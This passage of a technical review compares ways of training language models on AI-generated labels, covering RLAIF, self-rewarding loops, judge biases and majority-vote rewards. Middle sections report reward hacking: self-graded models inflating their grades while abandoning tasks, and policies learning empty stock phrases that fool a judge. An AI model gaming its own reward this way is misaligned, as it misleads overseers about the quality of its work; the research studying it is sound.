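Bai and colleagues had mixed human and AI labels, so their experiments could not show how well AI labels do alone. Lee and colleagues at Google trained separate reward models on each kind of label. The tasks were summarizing Reddit posts, replying helpfully in a dialogue and replying harmlessly. The judge was PaLM 2 Large, and the policy was the much smaller PaLM 2 Extra-Small. People compared the outputs, none of which were used for training, and the table gives the share of comparisons that the first-named model won. "Starting model" means the policy before reinforcement learning.

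| Comparison | Summaries | Summaries, equal length | Helpful dialogue | Helpful dialogue, equal length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLAIF vs starting model | 71% | 59% | 63% | 61% |
| RLHF vs starting model | 73% | 61% | 64% | 61% |
| RLAIF vs RLHF | 50% | 47% | 52% | 50% |
| RLAIF, extra-small judge vs starting model | 68% | 59% | – | – |
| Direct RLAIF, extra-small judge vs starting model | 74% | 65% | 66% | – |

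People rated 88% of the RLAIF policy's replies harmless, compared with 76% for RLHF and 64% for the starting model. Lee and colleagues estimate that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones.

The equal-length columns are a statistical model's estimates of how often each policy would win if it and its opponent wrote responses of the same length. Both kinds of training made summaries longer, from an average of 132 characters to 164 with RLAIF and 161 with RLHF, and the extra length accounts for more than half of their lead over the starting model. RLAIF still matches RLHF after the correction for length.

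The run with the extra-small judge matters most for unsupervised elicitation, because the judge was no larger than the policy. It agreed with human preferences on only 62.7% of summaries, compared with 78.0% for the large judge, yet the policy trained on its labels had a win rate of 68%, not significantly different from the 71% for the policy trained on the large judge's labels. Higher agreement with people also didn't lead to a better policy when the prompts differed. A reward model trained on labels from a basic prompt agreed with people 77.9% of the time, compared with 74.2% for a detailed prompt, but it produced the worse policy.

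With the same small judge, direct RLAIF beat the version with a reward model in 60% of head-to-head comparisons of summaries. Lee and colleagues credit the lack of a separate reward model that could become out of date. Another possible reason is that the judge rates one response at a time, so the order of two responses cannot affect its ratings. On helpful dialogue, the judge and the starting policy had identical parameters, so the model improved using its own ratings.

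### Where human supervision enters

Neither study is unsupervised in the sense that ICM is. Bai and colleagues used a base model as judge, but they included worked examples of the labelling task in its prompt, and their policy learned from a chat model's replies. They also rewrote some principles after seeing that the assistant overreacted, which is a form of human feedback on the results.

Lee and colleagues trained the RLAIF reward model only on AI labels, but every judge was a chat model already fine-tuned to follow instructions, and the summarization policy was first trained on human-written summaries. They also chose the judge's prompt for each task by how well its verdicts agreed with human preferences on 3,000 to 4,000 examples. This prompt selection probably mattered little, since the best prompts beat the basic one by less than two percentage points. Using a chat model as judge probably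 mattered more, but the study did not test a base model as judge.

A written principle is closer to a task description than to a label. ICM also needs a prompt that states what question the labels answer, so a fair baseline can include a principle as long as nobody revises it by checking the outputs against human judgments. A fair baseline has to leave out worked examples with human answers, because those are labels.

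Removing the examples may hurt a base model more than a chat model, because a base model often needs them to pick up the format. On Alpaca, though, a single randomly labelled example, which contains no human judgement, was nearly enough. Lee and colleagues used a chat model as the judge, and adding eight worked examples lowered its agreement with people on summaries from 77.4% to 69.8%.

A legitimate unsupervised baseline would therefore use the same base model to write the responses, judge them, and initialize both the reward model and the policy. Its prompt could state the criterion and include randomly labelled examples, but nobody would tune it on human preferences.

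### A base model as its own judge

*RLCD* (Yang, Klein and colleagues, 2023) provides the closest test, using RLAIF as a baseline for its own method. Base LLaMA-7B wrote pairs of replies, judged them without worked examples, and was then trained on its own judgments. In a second version, LLaMA-30B wrote and judged the pairs, but LLaMA-7B was still the policy.

Their own method, RLCD, needs no judge. It prompts the base model once for a harmless reply and once for a harmful one, and labels the first as better. People compared the trained models on a scale where the two scores add up to 9, so 4.5 is a tie. These are RLCD's scores:

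| Labels from | RLCD's opponent | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | Story outlines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | untrained LLaMA-7B | 5.44 | 6.52 | 6.02 |
| LLaMA-7B | RLAIF | 5.62 | 5.88 | 5.97 |
| LLaMA-30B | untrained LLaMA-7B | 5.59 | 6.42 | 5.03 |
| LLaMA-30B | RLAIF | 4.71 | 4.51 | 4.76 |

With the 7-billion-parameter judge, RLCD's lead over RLAIF on harmlessness and outlines was about as large as its lead over the untrained model, so RLAIF probably improved little on those tasks. This inference is indirect because the table does not compare RLAIF with the untrained model. With the larger judge, RLAIF nearly matched RLCD, but only the smaller judge meets the condition that the judge and policy are the same model.

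Yang and colleagues blame the weak result on noisy labels. Two replies to the same prompt are often equally good or equally bad, but the judge has to choose one anyway. In one example, a user wants to make a damaging claim about someone, and both replies help. LLaMA-7B still gave one a 58% chance of being better. More than half of its judgments were even closer to 50%, so the reward model learned largely from near-ties.

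There is little recent evidence on base-model judges. In *RLSR* (2025), Qwen 2.5 7B wrote integration problems, solved them and judged its own solutions. It improved by 8% over its starting version and then levelled off, which *RLSR* attributes to the judge staying fixed while the policy learned. *RLSR* calls the judge "base" because this training had not updated it, so the result doesn't show how well a model trained only to predict text could judge. Studies of judges also tend not to test base models in that role. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) included base models among those being judged, but all nine of its judges were chat models.

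### Biases in the judge

Judges are sensitive to the order of the responses. Lee and colleagues had the judge compare each pair twice, swapping the order, and counted how often it chose the same position both times. The large PaLM 2 did so on 18% of pairs, the small one on 21% and the extra-small one on 56%. A judge choosing at random would do so half the time. The large model usually favoured the first response, and the two smaller ones the second.

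The direction of position bias can vary even for one model. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini mostly chose the first response on 21 of 29 questions. In *BayesJudge* (2026), which used the summary benchmark SummEval, response order swayed the same model on 329 comparisons, and it favoured the second response on 273 of them. Claude Haiku 4.5 was swayed on 908 comparisons and favoured the first response on only one of them. A correction measured on one task may therefore make judgments worse on another.

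Averaging over both orders avoids having to know the direction. Suppose the judge's true preference for A, in log-odds, is $d$, and being shown first adds a bonus of $b$. The average preference for A is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\sigma(d+b) + \sigma(d-b)\big]$$

where $\sigma$ turns log-odds into a probability. This is above one half exactly when $d$ is positive, so the right response wins whatever the bonus. But a large bonus weakens the label. With $d = 1$, a judge without position bias gives A 0.73, while one with a bonus of 4 gives it only 0.52.

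Another correction is to keep only the pairs on which the judge gives the same verdict in both orders. *Grounding Language Models in Speech Does Not Fix "AI Flavor"* (2026) kept 307 of 382 pairs this way and used the verdicts directly in DPO. After training on the first 89 pairs, a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model won 18 of 24 held-out comparisons, lost 2 and tied 4. With a judge like the extra-small PaLM 2, the same filter would discard more than half of the data, and the remaining pairs would likely be the easy ones.

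Direct scoring has its own order effect when the judge follows a rubric (a list of scoring rules). *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) compared rankings from a fixed rubric order with rankings from a balanced set of orders. For GPT-OSS-120B, the least biased judge tested, the top-ranked response changed in 21% to 38% of cases. Shuffling the rubric is an easy remedy.

Length bias is harder to correct because people are sensitive to length too. Lee and colleagues' two policies wrote summaries of nearly equal length, so their AI judge seems to have rewarded length about as much as the human labels did. "Grounding Language Models in Speech" limited the bias by comparing only responses within 100 characters of each other.

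A judge may also favour its own writing, but in ordinary text this bias is difficult to separate from a real difference in quality. To isolate it, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, had ten models judge sets of story constraints, all chosen from one shared pool. When the judges did not know who had made a selection, the preference for their own disappeared. When a label named the author, they scored selections labelled as their own higher and those labelled as another's lower, whether or not the label was true. Hiding the author is a simple way to correct this bias.

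When one model writes both responses, the judge cannot favour one author over the other, but it could still favour the more familiar wording. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites earlier work that links self-preference to perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a text is under a model. Rewarding low-perplexity text would push the policy towards what it already tends to write, and neither averaging over response orders nor hiding the author would prevent that.

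### Self-judging as a consistency objective

The contrast between ICM and RLAIF seems clear, since ICM looks for labels that fit together and RLAIF asks for one verdict at a time. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency*, argue that RLAIF with the model as its own judge is also a way of making a model consistent. Their framework scores relationships between outputs instead of scoring each output alone. Some of these relationships hold between ordinary answers, such as giving the same answer to two phrasings of one question. Others hold between an answer and what the model says about it. For RLAIF, the score is

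$$\phi = y_{\text{meta}} \log p_\theta(y_1 \mid x_1)$$

where $y_1$ is the model's response to the prompt $x_1$, $p_\theta$ is the probability the model gives that response, and $y_{\text{meta}}$ is the grade the model gives it. Training raises $\phi$ by making highly graded responses more probable, so that the model's behaviour comes to match its own evaluations. With the grade held fixed, the gradient of this expression is the grade times the gradient of the log-probability. That is a basic reinforcement learning update, so the mathematics supports the claim.

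But the formula relates each response only to its own grade, so it doesn't require the grades for different questions to be consistent. In the earlier example, a judge might prefer the safe advice about the blocked drain but the dangerous dose for the headache. Direct RLAIF would train the policy on both verdicts, and each would satisfy the formula. ICM, by contrast, gave that mixed labelling by far the lowest score.

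The full RLAIF pipeline comes closer to ICM. Averaging over both orders makes the preferences for A over B and for B over A add up to one, which rules out the same contradiction as ICM's consistency rule for comparisons. The reward model then gives each response a single number, which removes the circular preferences that Li and colleagues note judges can have, such as preferring A to B and B to C but not A to C. Because the reward model has to fit every verdict, it will also tend to smooth over a label that conflicts with the general pattern. The remaining difference is that ICM uses the other labels to revise a doubtful one, while RLAIF leaves the judge's verdicts unchanged and relies on the reward model to average out the errors.

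Pres and colleagues also warn that a model can satisfy a consistency objective in a useless way, for example by being so cautious that it never contradicts itself. They recommend training on an outside objective at the same time or limiting how far the model can drift. For ICM, the useless solution is to label everything "true". In RLAIF, keeping the judge fixed prevents its grades from rising to suit the policy, but updating the judge along with the policy removes that protection.

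## Self-Rewarding Language Models and models that grade themselves

In self-rewarding, one model writes the responses, grades them and learns from the grades, so every update changes the judge as well as the policy. A better model may also be a better judge, in which case each round of training starts from more accurate rewards. But the grades can rise while the responses stay the same or get worse. A comparison with ICM also has to account for where the judge's ability came from, because in most published versions a good part of it came from people.

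### The original recipe

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, started from the base model Llama 2 70B. Their procedure, published in January 2024, runs as follows:

1. Fine-tune the base model on seed data, which consists of 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of how to grade an answer.
2. Generate new prompts by showing a language model eight existing ones and asking for more.
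3. Have the fine-tuned model write four responses to each new prompt.
4. Have the same model grade each response out of 5. Do this three times and average the grades.
5. Pair the highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one, and drop the prompt if their scores are equal.
6. Train the model on these pairs with DPO, then return to step 2 with the updated model.

The judge grades each response by adding up points, to a maximum of five. A response earns one point for being relevant, another for covering a substantial part of the question, a third for answering its basic elements usefully, a fourth for being a direct and well-organized answer from an AI assistant, and a fifth for expert quality with nothing superfluous. The model writes a short justification and then the total. Before any training on grading, the judge agreed with human rankings of response pairs 65.1% of the time with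 this prompt, and 26.6% of the time with another 5-point prompt that asked it to pick one of five descriptions of quality.

In a made-up example, a user asks how to get candle wax out of a tablecloth:

| Response | Three grades | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Harden the wax with ice, scrape it off, iron the rest into paper | 4, 5, 4 | 4.33 |
| Harden the wax with ice and scrape it off | 4, 4, 4 | 4.00 |
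| Wash the cloth in hot water | 4, 3, 4 | 3.67 |
| Buy a new tablecloth | 3, 2, 3 | 2.67 |

DPO trains on only one pair, with the first response preferred to the last. The two in the middle go unused. If the judge gave all four responses a 4, the prompt would yield no training data.

The first round of self-grading produced 3,964 pairs and the second 6,942. Yuan and colleagues call the model after seed training "iteration 1", so iterations 2 and 3 are the models after one and two rounds of self-rewarding:

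| Measure | Human answers only | Iteration 1 | Iteration 2 | Iteration 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo (AlpacaEval 2.0) | – | 9.94% | 15.38% | 20.44% |
| Average length of those responses | – | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |
| Judge's agreement with human rankings of pairs | 65.1% | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| Accuracy on GSM8K | 50.7% | 60.3% | 59.3% | 57.7% |

In two rounds of training, the model doubled its win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of 805 everyday prompts on which GPT-4 decides whether the model's response or GPT-4 Turbo's is better. The model also got better at grading, although the team added no new grading examples after the start. They guess that grading is a form of instruction following, so the two improve together.

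Responses also became more than twice as long, and Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that the judge that picks the winner may prefer length for its own sake. In their own blind comparison of outputs for 50 prompts, later iterations had a growing advantage over the model trained on human answers alone. But people are sensitive to length too, so this check does not rule out a length effect. Maths accuracy fell slightly. They conclude that the method mainly helps the model use knowledge it already has, which is what unsupervised elicitation is supposed to do.

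Self-Rewarding Language Models also tested a simpler variant, which added 11,254 responses with a perfect score to the supervised fine-tuning data instead of building preference pairs. This brought no measurable gain over the model trained on human answers alone, winning 29% of head-to-head comparisons and losing 30%. Using the grades to train the model to prefer its better responses over its worse ones did help.

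### How much of the signal came from people

This recipe is not unsupervised, because its seed data depend on human judgement. The 3,200 answers are human demonstrations from a public collection called Open Assistant, chosen because people had ranked them highest. The grading examples also rely on human judgement, though less visibly. Open Assistant has human rankings of replies but no grades or justifications, so Yuan and colleagues had a model trained on the human answers write the grades and justifications, then kept only the examples whose grades put the replies in the same order as the human rankings.

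Most of the judge's improvement came from those 1,630 examples, which raised its agreement with human rankings by 13.6 percentage points. Two rounds of self-rewarding added another 3.0. When the team ran the loop without the examples, the judge often failed to follow the grading format, and the scores it did give in that format tended to converge on 4. The same number of new prompts gave only 541 usable pairs in the first round and 429 in the second. The models still improved on their starting point, but they remained far behind the ones trained on grading examples. Even this run was not unsupervised, because it began from the 3,200 human answers.

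Self-Rewarding Language Models used two other kinds of outside help. A fixed chat model, Llama 2-Chat 70B, wrote the new prompts. This is fairly harmless, because a prompt contains no judgement of any answer, and a test against ICM would use an existing set of questions anyway. The second kind matters more, because another model's judgement helped choose the version that was reported. The team saved the model every 200 steps during training and used Claude 2, a chat model from Anthropic, to compare its outputs on 253 validation prompts and decide when to stop.

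### Three changes to the loop

Later work keeps the loop and changes one part of it. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) explicitly trains the judge. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) has the model judge individual steps of a mathematical solution. *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) trains two reward signals inside the same model to agree. All three papers also use plain self-rewarding as a baseline. The win rates below are length-controlled, meaning a statistical correction reduces the advantage of longer responses.

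| Change | Model | Measure | Plain self-rewarding | With the change | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training the judge | Llama 3 8B Instruct | AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate | 35.49% | 39.44% | 3.95 |
| Judging single steps | Qwen2.5-Math 7B | average of six maths benchmarks | 53.1% | 55.7% | 2.6 |
| Judging single steps | Qwen2.5-Math 72B | average of six maths benchmarks | 55.8% | 60.6% | 4.8 |
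| Making signals agree | Mistral 7B | AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate | 10.74% | 24.92% | 14.18 |
| Making signals agree | Mistral 7B Instruct | AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate | 24.01% | 35.02% | 11.01 |

In the original recipe, the judge improves only as a side effect of training the model to give better responses. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* added a third role, the meta-judge, in which the model grades its own judgements. For each prompt, the model writes seven responses and judges each of them 11 times. It then takes the response on which its grades vary most, compares its written judgements of that response in pairs, and picks the one in each pair that better follows the grading instructions. The best and worst judgements become a DPO pair for training the judge, alongside the usual pair of responses. To limit length, both this method and the baseline choose the shortest response among those with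 nearly the top score as the winner, and the longest among those with nearly the lowest score as the loser.

After three rounds the two methods were almost level, at 35.45% with the meta-judge and 34.87% without, and the gap opened only in the fourth. The team trained the judge only in the first two rounds, so if the benefit came from a better judge, it came late. On Arena-Hard, a set of more difficult prompts, the final scores were 29.1% with the meta-judge and 27.3% without, each with a margin of error of about two points. The evidence for a better judge is also weak. On 170 pairs that GPT-4 had already judged, the final model agreed with GPT-4 57.4% of the time, compared with 53.0% for plain self-rewarding, a difference of about eight pairs.

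Training the judge had a clearer effect on the grades. Over two rounds, the average grade for responses from the same unchanged model rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7. The meta-judge chose the judgement with the higher grade 63% of the time at first and 98% of the time after one round of training. It was instructed to choose the more accurate judgement, which should sometimes be the one with the lower grade. As the grades clustered closer to 5, the judge had less room to distinguish good responses from better ones.

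Zhang and colleagues have the model judge single steps because they argue that one grade for a long mathematical solution is too crude and unreliable a signal. In their test, GPT-4o's agreement with people was 0.88 when it compared two candidates for the next step and 0.32 when it graded whole solutions. In their version of the loop, the model writes six candidates for the next step, compares them in pairs and counts how many comparisons each one wins. The best candidate becomes the next step, and the best and worst together form a DPO pair. If all six tie, the model goes back a step. This repeats until the solution is complete.

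The lead over plain self-rewarding is less solid than the averages suggest. The six benchmarks count equally, but two of them, AIME 2024 and AMC 2023, have only 30 and 40 problems. Nine more problems solved on these two benchmarks account for nearly nine-tenths of the 72-billion-parameter model's 4.8-point lead. Its lead was less than one point on both GSM8K and MATH, a larger set of competition problems. The smaller model's 3.1-point lead on MATH is stronger evidence.

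This method also relies more heavily on outside supervision than the original did. The grading examples in its seed data came from a reward model trained on PRM800K, a collection of human judgments of solution steps, and OpenAI's o1 wrote the explanations. With three examples in its prompt, the 72-billion-parameter base model picked the better step 73.4% of the time. Seed training raised this to 95.6%, and three rounds of self-rewarding left it unchanged.

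**Making the model's signals agree.** A model trained with DPO contains a second reward signal besides its verdicts. The method implies that a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has the reward

$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

plus a term that depends only on the prompt and so cancels when two responses are compared. Here $\pi_\theta$ is the trained model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a reference model and $\beta$ sets the scale. A response that training has made more probable has a higher reward. Zhou and colleagues trained Mistral 7B with plain self-rewarding and checked this implied reward against the model's own verdicts. The two disagreed on 48% to 52% of pairs, about as often as two coin flips would. The verdicts themselves were right only about half the time on pairs from RewardBench.

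Their method adds a training loss that pulls the two preference probabilities together whenever one of them is confident. It then applies DPO only to pairs where both signals favour the same response. Another term, like the second half of the CCS formula, pushes the probabilities away from 0.5.

The gains in the table are the largest of the three, partly because the baseline barely moved. Plain self-rewarding took Mistral 7B from 10.65% to 10.74%. For the Instruct version, the raw win rate rose from 16.1% to 28.4%, but the length-controlled rate rose only from 23.5% to 24.0%, and responses grew from 1,549 characters to 2,871. Yuan and colleagues reported raw win rates, so some of their improvement may also have come from longer responses. Length need not explain all of it, because the length-limited baseline in *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* rose from 25.5% to 35.5% on the length-controlled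 measure.

Not all of the gain comes from agreement. Zhou and colleagues also averaged over four judge prompts and penalized length. Leaving out the consistency loss in the last round lowered the win rate from 24.92% to 22.69%, and leaving out the agreement filter lowered it to 22.43%. Both tests began from a model already trained for two rounds with the full method, so they measure only what each part contributed in the last round.

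Zhou and colleagues measure agreement between two signals about the same pair of responses, while ICM measures it between labels on different examples. Their two signals come from the same parameters, so a bias that affects both would pass the filter.

### What the 2026 theory guarantees

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, set out to prove that repeated self-rewarding improves a model. Their reward is the log-probability that the current model gives to a response:

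$$r_t(y \mid x) = \log \pi_t(y \mid x)$$

There is no judge prompt and no verdict. Each round looks for the model with the highest expected reward, minus a penalty for moving away from the current one. If the penalty has weight $\lambda$, the exact solution is

$$\pi_{t+1}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_t(y \mid x)^{1 + 1/\lambda}$$

Raising probabilities to a power above one and rescaling them makes the most likely response even more likely. In the example of the shirt whose price rises and then falls by 25%, suppose the model gives probability 0.45 to $40, which is wrong, 0.35 to $37.50, which is right, and 0.20 to $30. With $\lambda = 1$, the probability of $40 rises to 0.55 after one round and 0.71 after two, while that of $37.50 falls to 0.34 and then 0.26. The right answer would have gained in the same way if it had started as the most likely. The process helps when the model's most likely answer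 is right more often than an answer sampled at random from the model.

The theorem concerns the model's most likely response, $y_T^*$, after $T$ rounds with $n$ pairs each. It bounds the share of prompts on which the model gives that response a probability of $1-\delta$ or less:

$$P\big[\pi_T(y_T^* \mid x) \le 1-\delta\big] \;\lesssim\; \frac{A + B}{\gamma\,\delta\sqrt{n}}, \qquad A = c^{-1/2}, \qquad B = \kappa_0^{1/2}\,(1+\sqrt{nc})^{-(T-1)/2}$$

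The sign $\lesssim$ leaves out logarithmic factors. The number $c$ is the lowest probability the model gives its top response on any prompt in any round, and $\gamma$ is the smallest gap in log-probability between the top response and the runner-up. The quantity $\kappa_0$ measures how unsure the starting model is. It is the average, over prompts, of one divided by the probability of the top response, so a model that gives its top response probability 0.01 on every prompt has $\kappa_0 = 100$.

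Fu and colleagues also show that a single round can fail often when $\kappa_0$ is about as large as $n$. Extra rounds can at most halve their bound. They define $c$ over all rounds, including the starting model, so $1/c$ is never smaller than $\kappa_0$, and the term $A$ is always at least as large as the square root of $\kappa_0$. They interpret the term $B$ as showing that the effect of a poor start shrinks exponentially with more rounds, but an unsure start also keeps $A$ large, and $A$ does not shrink.

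$\kappa_0$ is very large for long responses. If the most likely reply has 100 tokens and each has a probability of 0.9, the whole reply has a probability of about 0.00003, and $\kappa_0$ is about 38,000. The first self-rewarding round for Llama 2 70B used about 4,000 pairs. With those figures the bound is well above 1, so it is uninformative, because no probability can exceed 1.

The larger limit is that the theorem counts a model as failing only if it is unsure of its own most likely response. A model that is sure passes, whether or not the response is correct, so one that becomes certain the shirt costs $40 satisfies the guarantee. Fu and colleagues defend the log-probability reward by citing experiments in which it outperformed trained reward models on reasoning tasks. Those results may justify studying this reward, but the proof does not carry over to a judge that reads a response and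 grades it, because such a judge can prefer a response that the policy rarely writes, which the log-probability reward by construction cannot do.

### When the grade itself is the reward

The original recipe turns the model's grades into preference pairs and trains only on the responses. A more direct method would use the model's own grade as a reinforcement learning reward. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2026) tests whether this leads to wireheading, in which a model raises its reward by interfering with how it is measured instead of doing the task.

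They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B under three conditions. In the Control condition, the reward was an outside score for the answer. In the Honest condition, the model also graded itself, but the reward was still the outside score. In the Selfgrade condition, the model's grade was the reward. Honest and Selfgrade used the same prompts, so any difference between them must come from whether the model's grade set the reward. Each run lasted 500 rounds over 100 examples of one of three tasks: classifying film reviews as positive or negative, single-digit arithmetic, and one-sentence summaries of news articles. For summaries, the outside score was ROUGE, which measures word overlap with a reference summary.

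Africa and Ting define grade inflation as the average grade minus the average accuracy, both between 0 and 1. In the Selfgrade condition, it reached about 0.92 on summaries and about 0.20 on film reviews. Llama's reward on summaries was about 0.95, while its accuracy was about 0.05, compared with about 0.20 in the Control condition. Arithmetic grades were inflated too, but Mistral still got 75% of the sums right, whereas Llama mostly abandoned its tasks. In the Honest condition, inflation was near zero or negative on reviews and arithmetic and about 0.55 on summaries.

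That last figure probably overstates the model's overconfidence. A decent summary can share few words with the reference, so the model's own grade of 0.7 may be more accurate than a ROUGE score of 0.2. The difference between the two conditions, about 0.37 on summaries, is a better measure of the reward's effect.

Africa and Ting also give a short proof that inflation is the best strategy. They assume that rewards lie between 0 and 1, that the model can always award itself a 1, and that honest work earns at most $r_{\text{task}} < 1$ on average. Future rewards are discounted by a factor $\gamma$ per step (not the $\gamma$ in the theorem above).

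1. A model that always awards itself a 1 collects $1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}$, and no strategy can collect more.
2. A model that works honestly for one step and then does the best it can collects at most $r_{\text{task}} + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}$.
3. The first total exceeds the second by at least $1 - r_{\text{task}}$, which is above zero.

If honest work earns at most 0.8, the model loses at least 0.2 at each step where it grades itself honestly. This argument requires honest grades to fall below 1. On single-digit arithmetic, a model that gets every sum right can honestly give itself a 1, so it gains nothing from inflating its grades. The proof also doesn't establish whether the answers will be good. Good and bad answers earn the same reward if both are graded 1, so the model has no incentive to either abandon the task or learn it, which fits the contrast between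 Mistral and Llama. Finally, the proof describes the best possible strategy, which a short training run may never find.

### A base model that grades itself

Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, come much closer to unsupervised elicitation. They used a base model, Qwen3-4B-Base, with no seed data and no examples of grading. The model solves a problem from GSM8K. The same model then reads the problem, the solution and the final answer, and the prompt asks "Is the answer correct?" The reward is the log-probability of "Yes". For each problem the model writes six solutions, and the update favours those with rewards above the group's average:

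$$A_i = r_i - \bar{r}$$

Accuracy rose from about 30% to more than 90%, closely tracking an otherwise identical run that used the true answers as rewards. This is some of the strongest evidence that a base model's own verdicts can train it. Part of the rise may be due to formatting. The scoring takes the answer from a box that the prompt tells the model to write, so a correct solution without a box scores zero, and 30% probably understates the model's initial ability.

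The judge does not generate the grade as part of its answer here, so training never directly reinforces a "Yes". Subtracting the group average also protects against a general rise in grades. If the judge doubled its probability of "Yes" for all six solutions, every $r_i$ would rise by the same amount and the $A_i$ would not change. Rentschler and Roberts found little difference between this live judge and a frozen copy of the starting model.

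They then trained for much longer, and accuracy dropped sharply while the reward kept rising, a collapse that can also happen with majority votes. The solutions had become formulaic, repeating the final answer over and over or including empty phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer". The policy had learned to write text that makes the judge output "Yes". Averaging the verdicts of four models, three of them frozen, made the reward smoother but led to the same collapse, so stock phrases that work on one judge evidently work on others.

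Giving the judge a few correct answers prevented this. In one run, the judge's prompt included the correct answer for 10% of the problems, and accuracy stayed stable. With 1%, accuracy declined only slightly. Rentschler and Roberts suggest that these problems anchor the judge's idea of correctness. On these problems, at least, the judge can check a persuasive wrong solution against the correct answer. This remedy requires golden labels, as does stopping training at peak validation accuracy. In a run without any labels, the reward would not have shown that accuracy was falling.

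In another experiment, the wording of the judge's question affected whether the policy learned to rely on an answer given in its prompt. The researchers included the correct answer with each training problem, then replaced it with a random one at test time. A model rewarded for matching the true answers learned to argue for whatever answer was in the prompt, as did a model whose judge was asked whether the answer was correct. When the judge was instead asked whether the solution led logically from the question to the answer, even if the answer was wrong, the model ignored the random answer and solved more than 80% of the problems.

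### Frozen judges and fixed labels

Freezing the judge removes the most direct route to a higher reward. In the Selfgrade condition, training on the grade makes high grades more probable regardless of the answer. In *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*, training the judge on its own preferences had much the same effect, even though the judge was not rewarded for giving high grades. Neither can happen if the judge's parameters do not change, so a given grade means the same at the end of training as at the start.

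The policy can still learn to produce responses that the frozen judge overrates, especially in a long run. Rentschler and Roberts saw this even at normal training lengths with two small frozen judges, SmolLM3 and Gemma 3, as accuracy under each peaked and then declined. Like the fixed reward models in RLAIF, a frozen judge may also become less reliable as the policy changes.

Fixing the labels before training also prevents this, because the model learns from a closed set of responses and a phrase it invents halfway through a run never earns a reward. The judge's original errors remain. Yuan and colleagues fixed their pairs before each round of DPO, and the responses still more than doubled in length over two rounds, most likely because the pairs already favoured longer ones. Running several rounds also brings back the feedback between training and grading, since the judge in each new round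 grades responses shaped by the previous round.

ICM also fixes its labels before fine-tuning, and the base model that scores them never changes. The fine-tuned model is therefore not trained against a judge it could exploit. The earlier search for labels can still exploit the scoring, for example by marking every statement "true".

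## Majority votes and confidence as reinforcement learning rewards

A stock phrase in a solution can raise a judge's grade without making the solution better. Majority-vote and confidence rewards don't use a judge. A majority-vote reward goes to answers that match the most common answer among the model's own samples. A confidence reward depends only on the probabilities the model gives to tokens as it writes. Neither needs a judging prompt, graded examples or a second model, so both count as unsupervised if training starts from a base model. Most experiments use maths problems, because researchers can repeat a run with the true answers as rewards and measure how much worse the model does with the substitute reward.

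### Three reward formulas

*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) collects the formulas for these rewards. RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks each answer, for example against a known number.

In TTRL (test-time reinforcement learning), the model writes $N$ solutions to a question, and a program extracts the final answers $a_1, \dots, a_N$. The reward for solution $i$ is

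$$r_i = \mathbf{1}\big[a_i = \text{most common of } a_1, \dots, a_N\big]$$

which equals 1 if the answer matches and 0 if it does not. The name refers to training on the test questions themselves, without their answers. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, proposed the same reward at about the same time and called it Self-Rewarded Training (SRT), although it involves no grading.

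Intuitor rewards token predictions that are far from uniform. If $U$ gives every token in the vocabulary the same probability and $\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})$ is the model's prediction for token $t$ of a response with $T$ tokens, the reward is

$$r = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} D_{\text{KL}}\big(U \,\|\, \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)$$

where $D_{\text{KL}}$, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another. RENT uses negative entropy instead:

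$$r = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} H\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)$$

Entropy, $H$, is zero when the model is certain of the next token and highest when all tokens are equally likely.

He and colleagues describe the two confidence rewards as functionally similar, but they can disagree. Here are the rewards for one token in a made-up vocabulary of four:

| Next-token probabilities | Intuitor | RENT |
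|---|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0 | −1.39 |
| 0.85, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.90 | −0.59 |
| 0.49, 0.49, 0.01, 0.01 | 1.27 | −0.79 |

RENT gives a higher reward to the second row, where the model puts most of its probability on one token. Intuitor gives a higher reward to the third, where the model splits nearly all its probability between two tokens and gives the others almost none. Intuitor's formula weights every token in the vocabulary equally, so in a real model the reward depends largely on how improbable the thousands of unsuitable tokens are.

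Most of these experiments use group relative policy optimization (GRPO). Like the update that Rentschler and Roberts used, GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each sample's reward, but it then divides by the spread of the group's rewards. If every sample gives the same answer to a question, they all get the same vote reward and the update is zero, so a question contributes to vote-based training only while the model's answers to it vary.

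### When the vote is right

Suppose a question has two possible answers, the model gives the right one with probability $p$, and it writes five solutions. The right answer wins the vote if it appears at least three times:

$$P(\text{vote is right}) = \sum_{c=3}^{5}\binom{5}{c}\,p^c(1-p)^{5-c}$$

| Correct solutions out of five | Model right 60% of the time | Model right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
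| 3 | 34.6% | 23.0% |
| 4 | 25.9% | 7.7% |
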